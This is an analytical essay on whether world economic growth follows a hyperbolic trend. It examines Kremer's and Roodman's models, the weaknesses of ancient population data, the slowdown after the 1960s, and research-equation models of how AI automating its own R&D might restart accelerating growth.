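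Kremer and Roodman both rely on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, for population figures from 10,000 BCE onward. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), the Yale economist Timothy Guinnane describes most of the Atlas's figures before 1500 as little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones give populations for Burma back to 400 BCE, but they cite only a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses that began in 1871. Their figures show Austria gaining exactly 250,000 people every fifty years from 1650 to 1800, and 35% of countries growing by the same amount between the years 1 and 1000. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel traced all of Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph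 in a book published decades earlier.

McEvedy and Jones also let their view of how population grows influence their estimates. They defended their world total for 1 CE partly on the grounds that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought everyone accepted. Guinnane quotes two scholars who called this "a dangerous circularity". Anyone who uses the Atlas to test how population grew is partly testing what McEvedy and Jones assumed.

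The economist Angus Maddison added estimates of income per person, which can be multiplied by population to give total output. His series starts in 1 CE, and for most places before 1500 it repeats the Atlas's population figures. He changed fewer than a quarter of them for the year 1000. The population series rarely differ by more than 30%, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because they were copied and adjusted from one another.

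Brad De Long extended the output series back a million years by inferring ancient incomes from ancient population growth. He relied on the pattern between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, when higher income per person went with faster population growth. His results poorly matched the early estimates Maddison later published. Maddison had income per person falling slightly between 1 and 1000 CE and then rising by a quarter up to 1500, whereas De Long had a large rise followed by a small one. Roodman instead assumed bare subsistence in 10,000 BCE and filled the gaps before 1500 by letting income rise and fall with population. His income figure therefore drops between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death made surviving Europeans richer.

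HYDE, a database of past populations and land use, gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. Its margins of error are 1% for the year 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

### Kremer's regression and Roodman's model

Kremer tested his theory with a regression, which fits a curve to scattered data. He compared the average growth rate in each interval between two dates with the population at the start of that interval. On data up to 1960, the regression gives a B of 1.22, with a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 0.112. Taken literally, this means the population growth rate was multiplied by about 2.3 each time the population doubled.

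Roodman credits Kremer with the only proper statistical test before his own, but found an inconsistency in it. If growth depends on size, a plague that halves the population also slows growth for generations afterwards. Kremer's regression gives every interval its own separate error, so it leaves out the way one shock affects later growth. Roodman built this effect into his equation:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

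Y is output, and dY is its change over a very short time dt. The term with s produces hyperbolic growth, and δ allows for steady losses such as wear and forgetting. The last term adds a random push, dW, at every moment, with a strength that depends on σ. Each push changes Y and so affects all later growth. Roodman chose the form of the random term partly because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misstate how random history was.

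He fitted the equation to several versions of the record and gave less weight to the older, less certain figures. For each version, he calculated the median date at which the quantity would become infinite, starting from its value in 2019.

| Series | Data after 1950 | B (standard error) | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output since 1 million BCE | yearly | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 |
| Output since 1 million BCE | every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 |
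| Output since 10,000 BCE | yearly | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 |
| Output since 10,000 BCE (preferred) | every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 |
| Population since 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 |

Roodman preferred ten-year data because yearly figures include booms and recessions, which can make growth look slower just after output has risen. He preferred to start in 10,000 BCE because language changed how ideas spread some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. When the equation is fitted to the longer series with yearly data after 1950, it also implies, oddly, a 98% chance as of 1 million BCE that humanity would never reach explosive growth.

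In the preferred version, the 95% range for the explosion year is 2031 to 2063, and the chance that growth never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. That figure assumes that the equation is exactly right and that shocks are independent, whereas Christiano points out that one stagnant period makes another more likely. For this reason he doesn't trust the model's dates and probabilities, and he says Roodman doesn't either. The study was posted to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026 but dates from June 2020, so its projection doesn't account for growth since 2019.

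This projection changes little if the ancient figures are all too high or all too low. When Roodman lowered every figure in proportion to its uncertainty, B fell to 0.49 and the median date moved to 2050; when he raised them all, B rose to 0.62 and the date moved to 2043. But because these checks shift all the old figures in the same direction, they don't test what happens if one figure is too high and the next too low, which could create or hide an acceleration between them.

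Roodman also checked whether earlier history could have predicted the Industrial Revolution. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.1. That result alone would be unremarkable, but output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even after Roodman added the preceding data to the fit. If the model were right, the chance that a particular three results in a row would all be this high is about one in a thousand. Roodman saw this as a strong sign that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. Since 1960, growth has instead fallen short of the model's predictions.

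### How one jump can look like a trend

A regression over the whole record can't distinguish a long acceleration from a single jump. Garfinkel gives the example of a population that doesn't grow before 1700 and grows by a steady 2% a year afterwards. Growth doesn't accelerate within either period, but the regression still finds a B above 0 because growth was slow when the population was small and fast when it was large.

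The effect can be big enough to account for the published estimates. Suppose that population grows from 4 million to 600 million at 0.05% a year, which takes about 10,000 years, and then to 7.6 billion at 1% a year, which takes about 250. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the first period is 49 million people and that of the second is 2.1 billion. Population is therefore 44 times as large at the second midpoint, and its growth rate is 20 times as high. A line through these two points has a B of about 0.8, which is between Roodman's estimate and Kremer's, even though the growth rate changed only once.

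The years before the Industrial Revolution are therefore the real test of a long trend. When Garfinkel ran a regression on population data up to 1700, he got a 95% interval for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This includes 0, so the data don't rule out constant exponential growth. His estimate of B became clearly greater than 0 only once he extended the data to about 1750.

The result depends on how much each interval counts. The oldest intervals span thousands of years and the newest only decades. When Garfinkel weighted them by length, B was clearly above 0 for most of the period. But this came mainly from the first interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without it, B again wasn't clearly above 0 until roughly the Industrial Revolution. The population figures in Roodman's series show why:

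| Period | Population at start and end (millions) | Doubling time at that pace (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 15,500 |
| 5000–3000 BCE | 5 to 14 | 1,350 |
| 3000–1000 BCE | 14 to 50 | 1,090 |
| 1000–200 BCE | 50 to 150 | 500 |
| 200 BCE–1000 CE | 150 to 265 | 1,460 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 438 | 690 |
| 1500–1700 | 438 to 603 | 430 |
| 1700–1820 | 603 to 1,042 | 150 |

Growth speeds up enormously after 5000 BCE, as farming spreads. Over the next six thousand years it speeds up and slows down again, and the population grows more slowly between 200 BCE and 1000 CE than it did four thousand years earlier. Growth accelerates steadily only after 1000 CE. Someone who expects random shocks could attribute the slow growth before 1000 CE to bad luck, while someone who expects separate eras could treat the whole middle of the table as one era.

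Garfinkel's interval extends to 0.5, a value at which every doubling of population would raise the growth rate by 41%, so it doesn't show that the growth rate was constant. Roodman objected that much of Garfinkel's review tests whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's simplest model, when the important question is whether B is above 0, since any positive value makes growth hyperbolic. Garfinkel accepted the point. He had started with B = 1 and only partly revised the document, because the archaeological data were too crude to test smaller values.

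Roodman also argued that Garfinkel hadn't said precisely what would count against each hypothesis. Any curve fits any data if an error term can absorb the difference, so a fair comparison has to specify how the errors behave. Garfinkel replied that with perfect data for 5000 BCE to 1700 CE, he would reject the hyperbolic view if B were significantly below 0.5. His actual interval ends at about 0.5, so the result of his own test is borderline. He doesn't put much weight on it anyway, because he considers the figures close to armchair guesses, and a more elaborate regression can't fix that.

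### Christiano's defence of a continuous acceleration

Christiano agreed that the population figures for 1 to 1500 CE are very unreliable, but didn't think this favoured separate eras. The main alternative to one trend is a sum of exponentials like Hanson's. With one exponential each for foraging, farming and industry, it has six adjustable numbers, not counting any for randomness. Roodman's equation has four, including the one for randomness. Extra adjustable numbers usually improve a model's fit even if the model is wrong, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. Christiano added that three exponentials fit the data since 1500 terribly, which are the best data available.

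Garfinkel answered that a change of era needn't look like a neat sum of exponentials, because new methods spread unevenly around the world. The years after 1500 were also unusual. Potatoes and maize arrived from the Americas and let farmers in Europe and Asia feed many more people, a boost that could happen only once. The alternative he finds most likely drops the exponentials and treats growth before industry as irregular, with a rough upper limit on its rate in each era. This avoids the objection about fit, but almost any premodern data would be compatible with it, so the data can't support it much.

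Christiano's most specific argument starts from the roughly fivefold growth of output between 1 CE and 1700. If that pace had been normal since the beginning of farming, output would have grown 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000-fold, in the ten thousand years before 1 CE. In Roodman's series, it grew 49-fold. A 13,000-fold rise would mean that the whole world produced about $6 million a year in 10,000 BCE, enough to keep only 15,000 people alive. The early estimates are unreliable, but they are hardly that far off, so growth must have sped up at some point.

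The argument is sound, but it mostly reflects how slow growth was before 5000 BCE. From 5000 BCE to 1 CE, population in the same series grew 34-fold. At the pace of 1 to 1700 CE, it would have grown 43-fold, which is practically the same given the uncertainty. The corresponding figures for output are 39-fold and 118-fold, but output grew only about 1.3 times as fast in the later period. Christiano's argument therefore relies on the same early interval as Garfinkel's weighted regression. It shows that growth was slower before farming spread than afterwards, which supporters of separate eras also believe.

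Christiano noted that the result depends heavily on the figure for 1 CE. If that figure is too low and the true growth from then to 1500 was only twofold, the same calculation predicts 100-fold growth over the earlier ten thousand years, which is quite believable. He provisionally accepted that an error this large was possible and would remove one of the data points in favour of continuous acceleration.

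His last argument is that if growth tends to speed up once every few doublings of the economy, a century in which output doubles several times provides more evidence about acceleration than a millennium in which it hardly changes. In Roodman's series, output doubled 7.4 times between 10,000 BCE and 1500, and 8.1 times since. By this measure, the past five centuries provide slightly more evidence than the 115 before them, and growth accelerated strongly in those five. Garfinkel's regression doesn't weight periods by doublings.

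The right weighting depends on the question. A forecaster who wants to know how often growth has sped up per doubling has good reason to weight by growth, as Christiano does. But that weighting can't settle whether one process lasted from early settlements like Jericho to the steam engine, because both sides predict fast growth after 1800. Only the earlier record can show whether growth was already speeding up before then.

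### What archaeologists have found since

Archaeologists can estimate past populations without the Atlas. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bones and other remains, so the number of radiocarbon dates from each century gives a rough measure of how many people lived in a region. Researchers adjust the counts because older remains are more likely to have decayed.

In the regional studies that Garfinkel reviewed, population typically surges within a few thousand years and then stays flat or declines. Researchers often link the surge to the start of intensive farming. During these surges, regional populations grew about as fast as the world population is usually estimated to have grown between 1 and 1500 CE. This pattern looks more like separate bursts than a steady acceleration.

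Christiano wasn't convinced, because the supposed turning point differs from one region to the next, and in most cases people there had already been farming for some time. He suspected that the turning points had been chosen after seeing where the curve rose. When he fitted curves to simulated populations that grew continuously but with random shocks, two unrelated exponentials often seemed to fit as well. He also doubted that radiocarbon dates can track population while people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that the dates are practically useless for settling this dispute.

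Alex Lintz, who worked with Garfinkel, later tested Kremer's theory on radiocarbon data in a master's thesis. He found a few jumps, long periods of stagnation, and no clear tendency for larger populations to grow faster until the past few hundred years. China's population, for example, seems to have stagnated for thousands of years after farming began there. Lintz warned that he had rushed parts of the work.

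Another analysis does not fit well with either gradual acceleration or a jump with farming. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, estimate that populations worldwide grew at a constant rate of about 0.04% a year during most of the past 12,000 years. At that rate, a population doubles every 1,700 years and grows 55-fold in 10,000 years, not far from the 42-fold growth in the standard series up to 1 CE. Societies that were taking up farming grew no faster than foragers of the same period.

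An average over thousands of years can also hide large swings. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* reconstructs population growth between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago and finds cycles lasting several centuries on all six inhabited continents. The cycles often coincided with changes in solar activity, and in Europe growth was closely related to climate stability. If climate caused many of the surges in growth, they are weak evidence about whether larger populations innovate faster. Roodman's model could treat them as random shocks, but the shocks in his model don't come in cycles.

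*Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* is more favourable to the one-cause view. It attributes repeated waves of faster growth, among hunter-gatherers as well as farmers, to feedback between population and technology. On this account, industrial societies went through the same process with fossil fuels as a rich new source of energy. If so, the ideas loop is real but ran in separate bursts, many of which ended in crisis. *A model of long-term population growth* leaves open whether the rise of farming was a unique revolution or one example of a more general process.

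### What the record can decide

The historical record rules out a constant growth rate for the world economy. It also makes a perfectly smooth hyperbola very unlikely, because nineteenth-century growth departs from the curve even in Roodman's model, which allows for random shocks. The data can't distinguish one noisy acceleration from two large jumps, one with farming and one with industry. Better statistical methods won't change this as long as the data they use are the same guesses.

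Societies that had no contact with each other amount to separate experiments, though there are only a handful and they differed in much besides population. Kremer found that, among such societies, those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth. This supports the ideas loop without depending on the shape of the world curve. Roodman considered fitting his model to separate continents but decided against it, because Eurasia dominates the world total, so its curve adds little, and the figures for the Americas before European contact are too few and too uncertain.

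The historical record therefore supports Martin's coincidence argument less than the straight line on Roodman's chart suggests. The argument applies as he put it if there was a single acceleration. But if growth jumped twice, AGI would have no continuous trend to continue, and a supporter of one cause would have to show that the same loop produced both jumps. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky considers a mixture possible, with growth accelerating smoothly in some periods and changing mode in others. He thinks losing the historical trend would weaken the case for explosive growth from AI only somewhat, because that case rests mostly on economic models of what happens when machines can do the work of people.

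## The slowdown since the 1960s and the timing of AGI

The 1960 forecast of an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026 came from Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found that a hyperbola with a scale exponent of about 1 fitted them well:

population = 179 billion / (years remaining)^0.99

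The estimated date is 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. Within that range, von Foerster and his two colleagues picked his birthday, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) points out. They reasoned that crowding slows the growth of fruit flies in a bottle because the flies compete for food, but people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might remove more of the obstacles to its own growth.

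That Friday has passed. The world has about 8.3 billion people, and the population is growing by 0.83% a year, according to Statistics Times' *World population*. Growth peaked at 2.28% in 1963, three years after the forecast, although some estimates put the peak a few years later. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster described the pattern correctly just as it stopped holding.

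### How the trend broke

In 1963 the population was growing faster than the roughly 1.5% a year the formula required, and by 1970 it was about 13% larger than predicted. Its growth rate dropped below the formula's in the mid-1970s, but the lead took another two decades to disappear. Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the end date. By 2020 the formula predicted more than 25 billion people. Anyone watching only the population's size, not its growth rate, would have noticed the break about twenty years late.

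Growth in world output also slowed, but in a less simple pattern. The table gives average annual growth rates calculated from Roodman's series. The last column is the growth rate his fitted formula gives for an economy the size of the world's at the start of each period.

| Period | Population | Output per person | Total output | Rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
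| 1960–1970 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| 1970–1980 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 1.4% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 1.2% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.6% | 6.0% |

In the 1950s and 1960s, the world economy grew more than twice as fast as the formula gives for its size. Growth fell below the formula's rate only in the 1980s. Part of the slowdown was therefore the end of an unusual boom, in which many countries were catching up with the richest one. French output per person, for example, grew by about 4% a year from 1950 to 1973 and by 1.3% a year from 1973 to 2019.

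Output per person in the United States, which has long been near the technological frontier, grew at a steady rate that neither rose during the industrial age nor fell much after 1960. World output could keep accelerating after 1820 because population growth was still rising and more countries were industrialising. No single date therefore marks the end of the old driver of acceleration, and growth per person at the frontier had stopped accelerating long before the first computer was built.

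### An explosion in 2001

The world has departed far from accelerating growth. In 1965, output was growing at about 5% a year. If it had followed a hyperbola with B at 0.55 from then on, it would have become infinite after 1 / (0.55 × 0.05), or about 36, years, in 2001.

| Year | Output on the curve (trillions of 1990 dollars) | Growth rate on the curve | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 10.7 | 5% | 10.7 |
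| 1975 | 19 | 6.9% | 16.6 |
| 1985 | 46 | 11% | 23.0 |
| 1995 | 255 | 29% | 30.9 |
| 2000 | 4,200 | 133% | 36.8 |

This illustration exaggerates the gap because it starts in the middle of the post-war boom. Roodman's formula gives a growth rate of about 2.5% for an economy the size of the world's in 1965. Starting from that rate, the explosion would come in about 2038. An AGI boom that began today would be 25 years late by the first calculation and 12 years early by the second.

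### Alexander's cancelled singularity

In 2019, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote an influential essay about the break, drawing on a conversation with Christiano. He plotted how long the world economy took to double at different dates. Until about 1960, the points lay near a line that would reach a doubling time of zero in the early twenty-first century. After about 1960, doubling times stopped shrinking. Alexander called this the cancellation of the singularity and attributed it to the end of accelerating population growth.

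Alexander suggested that industry had partly made up for slower population growth. One person with a tractor can do the work of many, so machines let output grow faster than human reproduction alone would have allowed. But "tractors can't invent things", so an economy that turned its surplus into tractors instead of people gained labor without gaining researchers. AI could turn money into researchers again. Alexander thought this would bring back hyperbolic growth, even if the AI wasn't much smarter than people, until some other bottleneck stopped it.

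This applies the ideas loop to the recent past, so an AGI takeoff would be the same process as the old acceleration, resuming after an interruption. Alexander called this part of the essay very speculative. His British figures also give the theory only modest support. They roughly fit a hyperbola from about 1650 to 1850, but not before, when repeated plagues kept the population down, or after, when birth rates fell. Two centuries is a short stretch of a process that supposedly ran for ten thousand years, although a single country's growth can differ from the world's.

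### Vinding's case that growth has peaked

The writer Magnus Vinding reads the same slowdown as a sign that the fastest growth is behind us. He estimates that the underlying growth rate of the world economy had fallen to about 2.65% by 2021. Progress in computing had also slowed, on measures such as processor speed, hard drive prices and the energy needed for each calculation. Some technologies have little room left to improve. Many electric motors and pumps are already about 90% efficient, and messages cross the world at close to the speed of light.

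One reader accused Vinding of cherry-picking his examples, and cited heat pumps and farming as technologies with much room to improve. A perfect heat pump could deliver about 30 units of heat per unit of electricity when it is 10°C colder outside than inside, but current ones deliver about four. A typical field turns about 0.1% of the sunlight that reaches it into food. Vinding answered that his examples weren't meant to be representative, and that some large gains, such as the move to near-instant communication, can happen only once. The reader also pointed out that slower population growth accounts for much of the decline in world growth, which an ideas-loop theorist would expect.

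Vinding's deeper argument is that human thinking is only one of many limits on progress. Human brains have hardly changed in 20,000 years, while tools have improved enormously, and each generation of tools helps people make the next. Since about 1950, computers have overtaken people at one mental task after another. If thinking were the main bottleneck, growth should have risen as machines took over more of it. Vinding therefore expects growth to stay close to its recent trend even if AI surpasses people at nearly everything.

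But Davidson's cheese sandwich example gives another explanation for the same record. A single step that still needs a person can hold back all the others. Both accounts fit the past seventy years because they differ on what happens when machines take over all the steps, which machines have never yet done.

### Is steady growth the normal state?

Many economists would think that neither a cancelled singularity nor a peak needs much explanation. They see the long acceleration as a one-time transition from farming to industry, and steady growth as normal for a mature economy. Roodman describes the forecast that follows from this view, in which poorer countries catch up, population growth slows or stops, and world growth settles at 2.5% a year or less this century.

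A model by the economists Oded Galor and David Weil shows how one set of causes could produce such a transition. It links birth rates, education, technology and land to explain the long period of poverty, the industrial revolution and the later fall in birth rates. Roodman concedes that models like this explain both the industrial revolution and the steadiness of recent growth better than his own formula.

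He replies that theory explains acceleration more easily than steady growth. When output is used to increase every input, growth is almost never steady. Solow and the economist Trevor Swan built the standard model of steady growth to explain the relative stability of the preceding decades, not ten thousand years of history.

The reply shows that steady growth is a puzzle, but not that it is about to end. Two centuries of fairly good American data are better evidence than guesses about the Bronze Age. If steady growth is the normal state, a boom from AGI would not be the return of an interrupted trend, and would have to be caused by AI itself.

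### Growth in 2025 and 2026

AI has not yet brought acceleration back. World output grew by 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). Roodman's formula gives annual growth of about 7% even for the smaller economy of 2019. War in the Middle East has hidden only a little of any effect AI may have had, since the IMF estimates that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route, reduced growth in 2026 by about 0.3 percentage points.

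So far, AI has raised growth mostly because companies are spending heavily on data centres and chips. This spending raises output whether or not the investment later makes the economy more productive. The IMF wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether this demand will lead to faster productivity growth (reported in Business Standard, *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists*, 2026).

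American productivity figures are somewhat more encouraging. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). At the newer rate, output per hour doubles in 32 years instead of 47. The headline's 3.6% is one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate, and productivity rose only 2.1% over the full year.

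AI can't explain all of this improvement, because the period begins three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Productivity growth also hasn't sped up as the models have improved. It was 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). Such figures vary a lot from year to year, so they don't show that AI has failed either. Workers' share of output has fallen to 53%, the lowest since records began in 1947. This would be expected if machines were replacing people, but other changes can lower the share too.

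### Why AGI might arrive now

If AGI makes growth accelerate within the next few decades, it will do so soon after the old driver of acceleration failed. Alexander explains how AGI could replace that driver, but not why the two events would be so close in time. Some of the apparent coincidence comes from how people choose the end date.

Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted their date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Alexander similarly thought that an economist in almost any era would have predicted the early twenty-first century. But estimates based on single periods vary much more. With B set to 1, growth in Roodman's population figures between 1000 BCE and 1 CE implies an infinite population in about 425 CE. Growth over the next thousand years implies 2730, and growth from 1000 to 1500 implies about 2270. Growth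 from 1913 to 1960 implies 2027, almost exactly von Foerster's answer, but by 1960 that date was less than seventy years away.

Even von Foerster's original data fit an end date of around 2100 reasonably well if the exponent changes from 0.99 to 1.17, according to *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets readers adjust the formula. One of Alexander's readers similarly objected that his chart counted years back from 2020. When the reader used 2050 or 2100 instead, the most recent points fell nearly in line with the rest, and the slowdown almost vanished. Alexander answered with a chart by Christiano that used the size of the economy in place of dates and still showed the slowdown. The slowdown is therefore real, but the date at which AGI was "due" depends largely on how the curve is fitted.

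AGI may also be too late for its timing to need a special explanation. Davidson dates the start of falling birth rates in developed countries to about 1880, so the loop had been weakening there for some 140 years before anyone seriously claimed to have built AGI. AGI would therefore restart a similar kind of growth after a long gap, rather than take over as soon as the loop began to weaken and continue the old trend on schedule.

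The most useful explanation is still the shared cause suggested earlier, that rising incomes both lower birth rates and pay for computers. None of the growth studies discussed here explains the timing of AGI this way, so it remains an inference. But South Korea fits it well. Popular Science lists it among the countries worried about falling birth rates, and IMF figures reported in Business Standard show that South Korea and Taiwan supply almost two-thirds of the recent increase in computing hardware trade.

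The slowdown needn't have prevented AGI, because building it depends on how much wealth and knowledge the world has, not on whether growth is accelerating. World output was nearly nine times as large in 2019 as in 1960. If output had followed the explosive curve from 1965, it would have reached its 2019 level in about 1989. If AGI needed an economy of that size, the slowdown delayed it by about thirty years.

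Another of Alexander's readers took the dates to show that fast progress keeps moving to a new field, which is a version of the one-pattern view. Von Foerster's law failed after 1960, Moore's law appeared in 1965, and as Moore's law weakened in the 2010s, the computing power used for the largest AI models began to double every few months. But world growth fell for decades while Moore's law held, so Moore's law did not replace population as the driver of growth. Chips were too small a part of the economy to make up the difference. The argument also depends on picking three successful trends after the fact and ignoring the technologies that stalled.

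Chance can explain any remaining coincidence in timing. AGI could not have come before electronic computers, so its timing should be judged against the period since their invention rather than the ten thousand years since the first farms. If AGI had been equally likely to arrive in any year between 1950 and 2250, it would have had a one in three chance of arriving within a century of the 1963 peak in population growth. Even a close match in dates can be a coincidence. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which some people think is AGI, about two months before 13 November 2026, the Friday on which von Foerster's formula predicted that population would become infinite. But the formula was about the number of people, and it had stopped working more than thirty years earlier.

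## Does AI research obey the equation of past growth?

If AGI restarts the ideas loop, the effect will probably appear first in AI research, because AI systems can work on their own successors before they can run farms or factories. Economists who model this have mostly taken an equation for human research and assumed that it also holds for AI, so the use of the same equation is not evidence that past growth and an AGI takeoff have the same cause. Any such evidence has to come from the equation's parameter values and what its variables represent.

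### The research equation

The equation is a fuller version of the one Kremer took from Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas or, for AI, the efficiency of software, meaning how much a given amount of computing power achieves. dA/dt is the amount A gains per year, L is research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ measures how much progress rises when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, but if it is below 1, progress less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β, which equals 1 − φ in the simpler equation, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

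Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ / A^β. If the number of researchers grows at a constant rate n, the growth rate of A settles at a constant level, as it does in the simpler equation:

growth rate of A = λ × n / β

The return to research, r = λ/β, is the percentage by which A eventually rises when research labour rises by 1%. Bloom and colleagues' figures for American research imply a φ of about −2.1, and so a β of about 3.1. If λ is 1, r is only about a third.

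### When AI supplies the labour

Once AI systems can do all the research, software itself determines how much labour there is. Ord writes L as C × A, where C is the computing power devoted to research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The equation becomes

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With computing power fixed, this has the same form as the formula for long-run economic growth, with scale exponent B = λ − β and constant s = δ × C^λ. Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r, the ratio λ/β, is above 1. Ord instead uses r for 1 + λ − β, the exponent of A in the equation for dA/dt. The two definitions are easy to confuse because acceleration begins above 1 on both. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 2 but Ord's exponent is 1.5.

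The software loop must meet a stricter condition than the old loop for growth to accelerate. In Kremer's farming economy, with α at two-thirds, doubling technology led to eight times as many people, so growth could accelerate if β was below 3. Doubling the efficiency of software only doubles the number of AI researchers, so with λ at 1, growth can accelerate only if β is below 1. If ideas in AI got harder to find as quickly as they have in American research generally, the software loop would slow down from the start.

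But in this version of the model, AI researchers can only grow in number. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### How high the return to research is

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, contains the most prominent recent estimate. It relies on earlier work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r in three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration, but the 90% intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last excludes a slowdown.

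To see how fast progress might become, Chan and colleagues average the three subfields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A raises its growth rate by about 31% and takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the present pace of software progress in training. Growth then becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, which take about 17 months. At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. If the equation still held, A would become infinite about two months later.

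The λ of 1.40 is suspicious because economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, since people who work at the same time get in each other's way. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting authors on published papers, which may miss other inputs that grew alongside the number of authors. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, β is 0.72 and the difference between λ and β shrinks to 0.28. The tenfold speed-up then takes about 12 doublings and 23 months. That is still very fast, so the doubt about λ matters less than whether r is above 1.

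Chan and colleagues give reasons to think estimates of r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly during the years they studied, so some apparent gains from research may have come from more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training. The number of researchers is also a poor measure of their quality, and many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one.

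A simpler estimate comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort, which in their model includes staff and computing power. They assume that both triple every year, so r is exactly 1, the borderline. But they also list other estimates of how fast AI software improves, and the same calculation gives very different answers for these:

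| What the estimate covers | Gain in efficiency per year | r if research effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| Main training of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Main training of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Main training, the estimate they use | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

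These figures can't establish whether r is above or below 1, but they suggest that it is higher in AI research than in American research as a whole, as the software loop requires.

### Why 0.39 is not the old exponent

Roodman's preferred estimate of B for world output is 0.55, and his yearly data since 10,000 BCE give 0.43. The value of 0.39 for AI research is close to the second figure, but this doesn't show that AI research follows the old curve. Roodman's exponent describes how the growth of world output depends on its level, whereas the 0.39 describes that relationship for software efficiency.

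The exponent also changes with the unit of measurement. If the useful work AI does rises with the square of software efficiency, the same progress has an exponent of 0.39 for efficiency but about 0.2 for useful work. If useful work rises only with the square root of efficiency, its exponent is 0.78. To compare AI with past growth, economists would need to know how much a given improvement in AI raises output. Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence about this. In one survey they cite of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

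Whether a system's performance becomes infinite can depend on how it is measured. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If it stops making mistakes, this time becomes infinite, but its reliability measured as a percentage is 100%. A system could achieve that on routine computer tasks and still be unable to do original research.

Even if the exponents matched, growth would not necessarily stay on the old curve, because it also depends on the constant s. AI software currently doubles in efficiency within months, while world output takes about two decades to double.

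### How long one round takes

The research equation treats progress as continuous, but an AI system can't benefit from a better successor until that successor exists. Ord calls the time for one round of this feedback loop the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. For example, a system that squared its ability every three months would improve extremely fast but never become infinitely capable.

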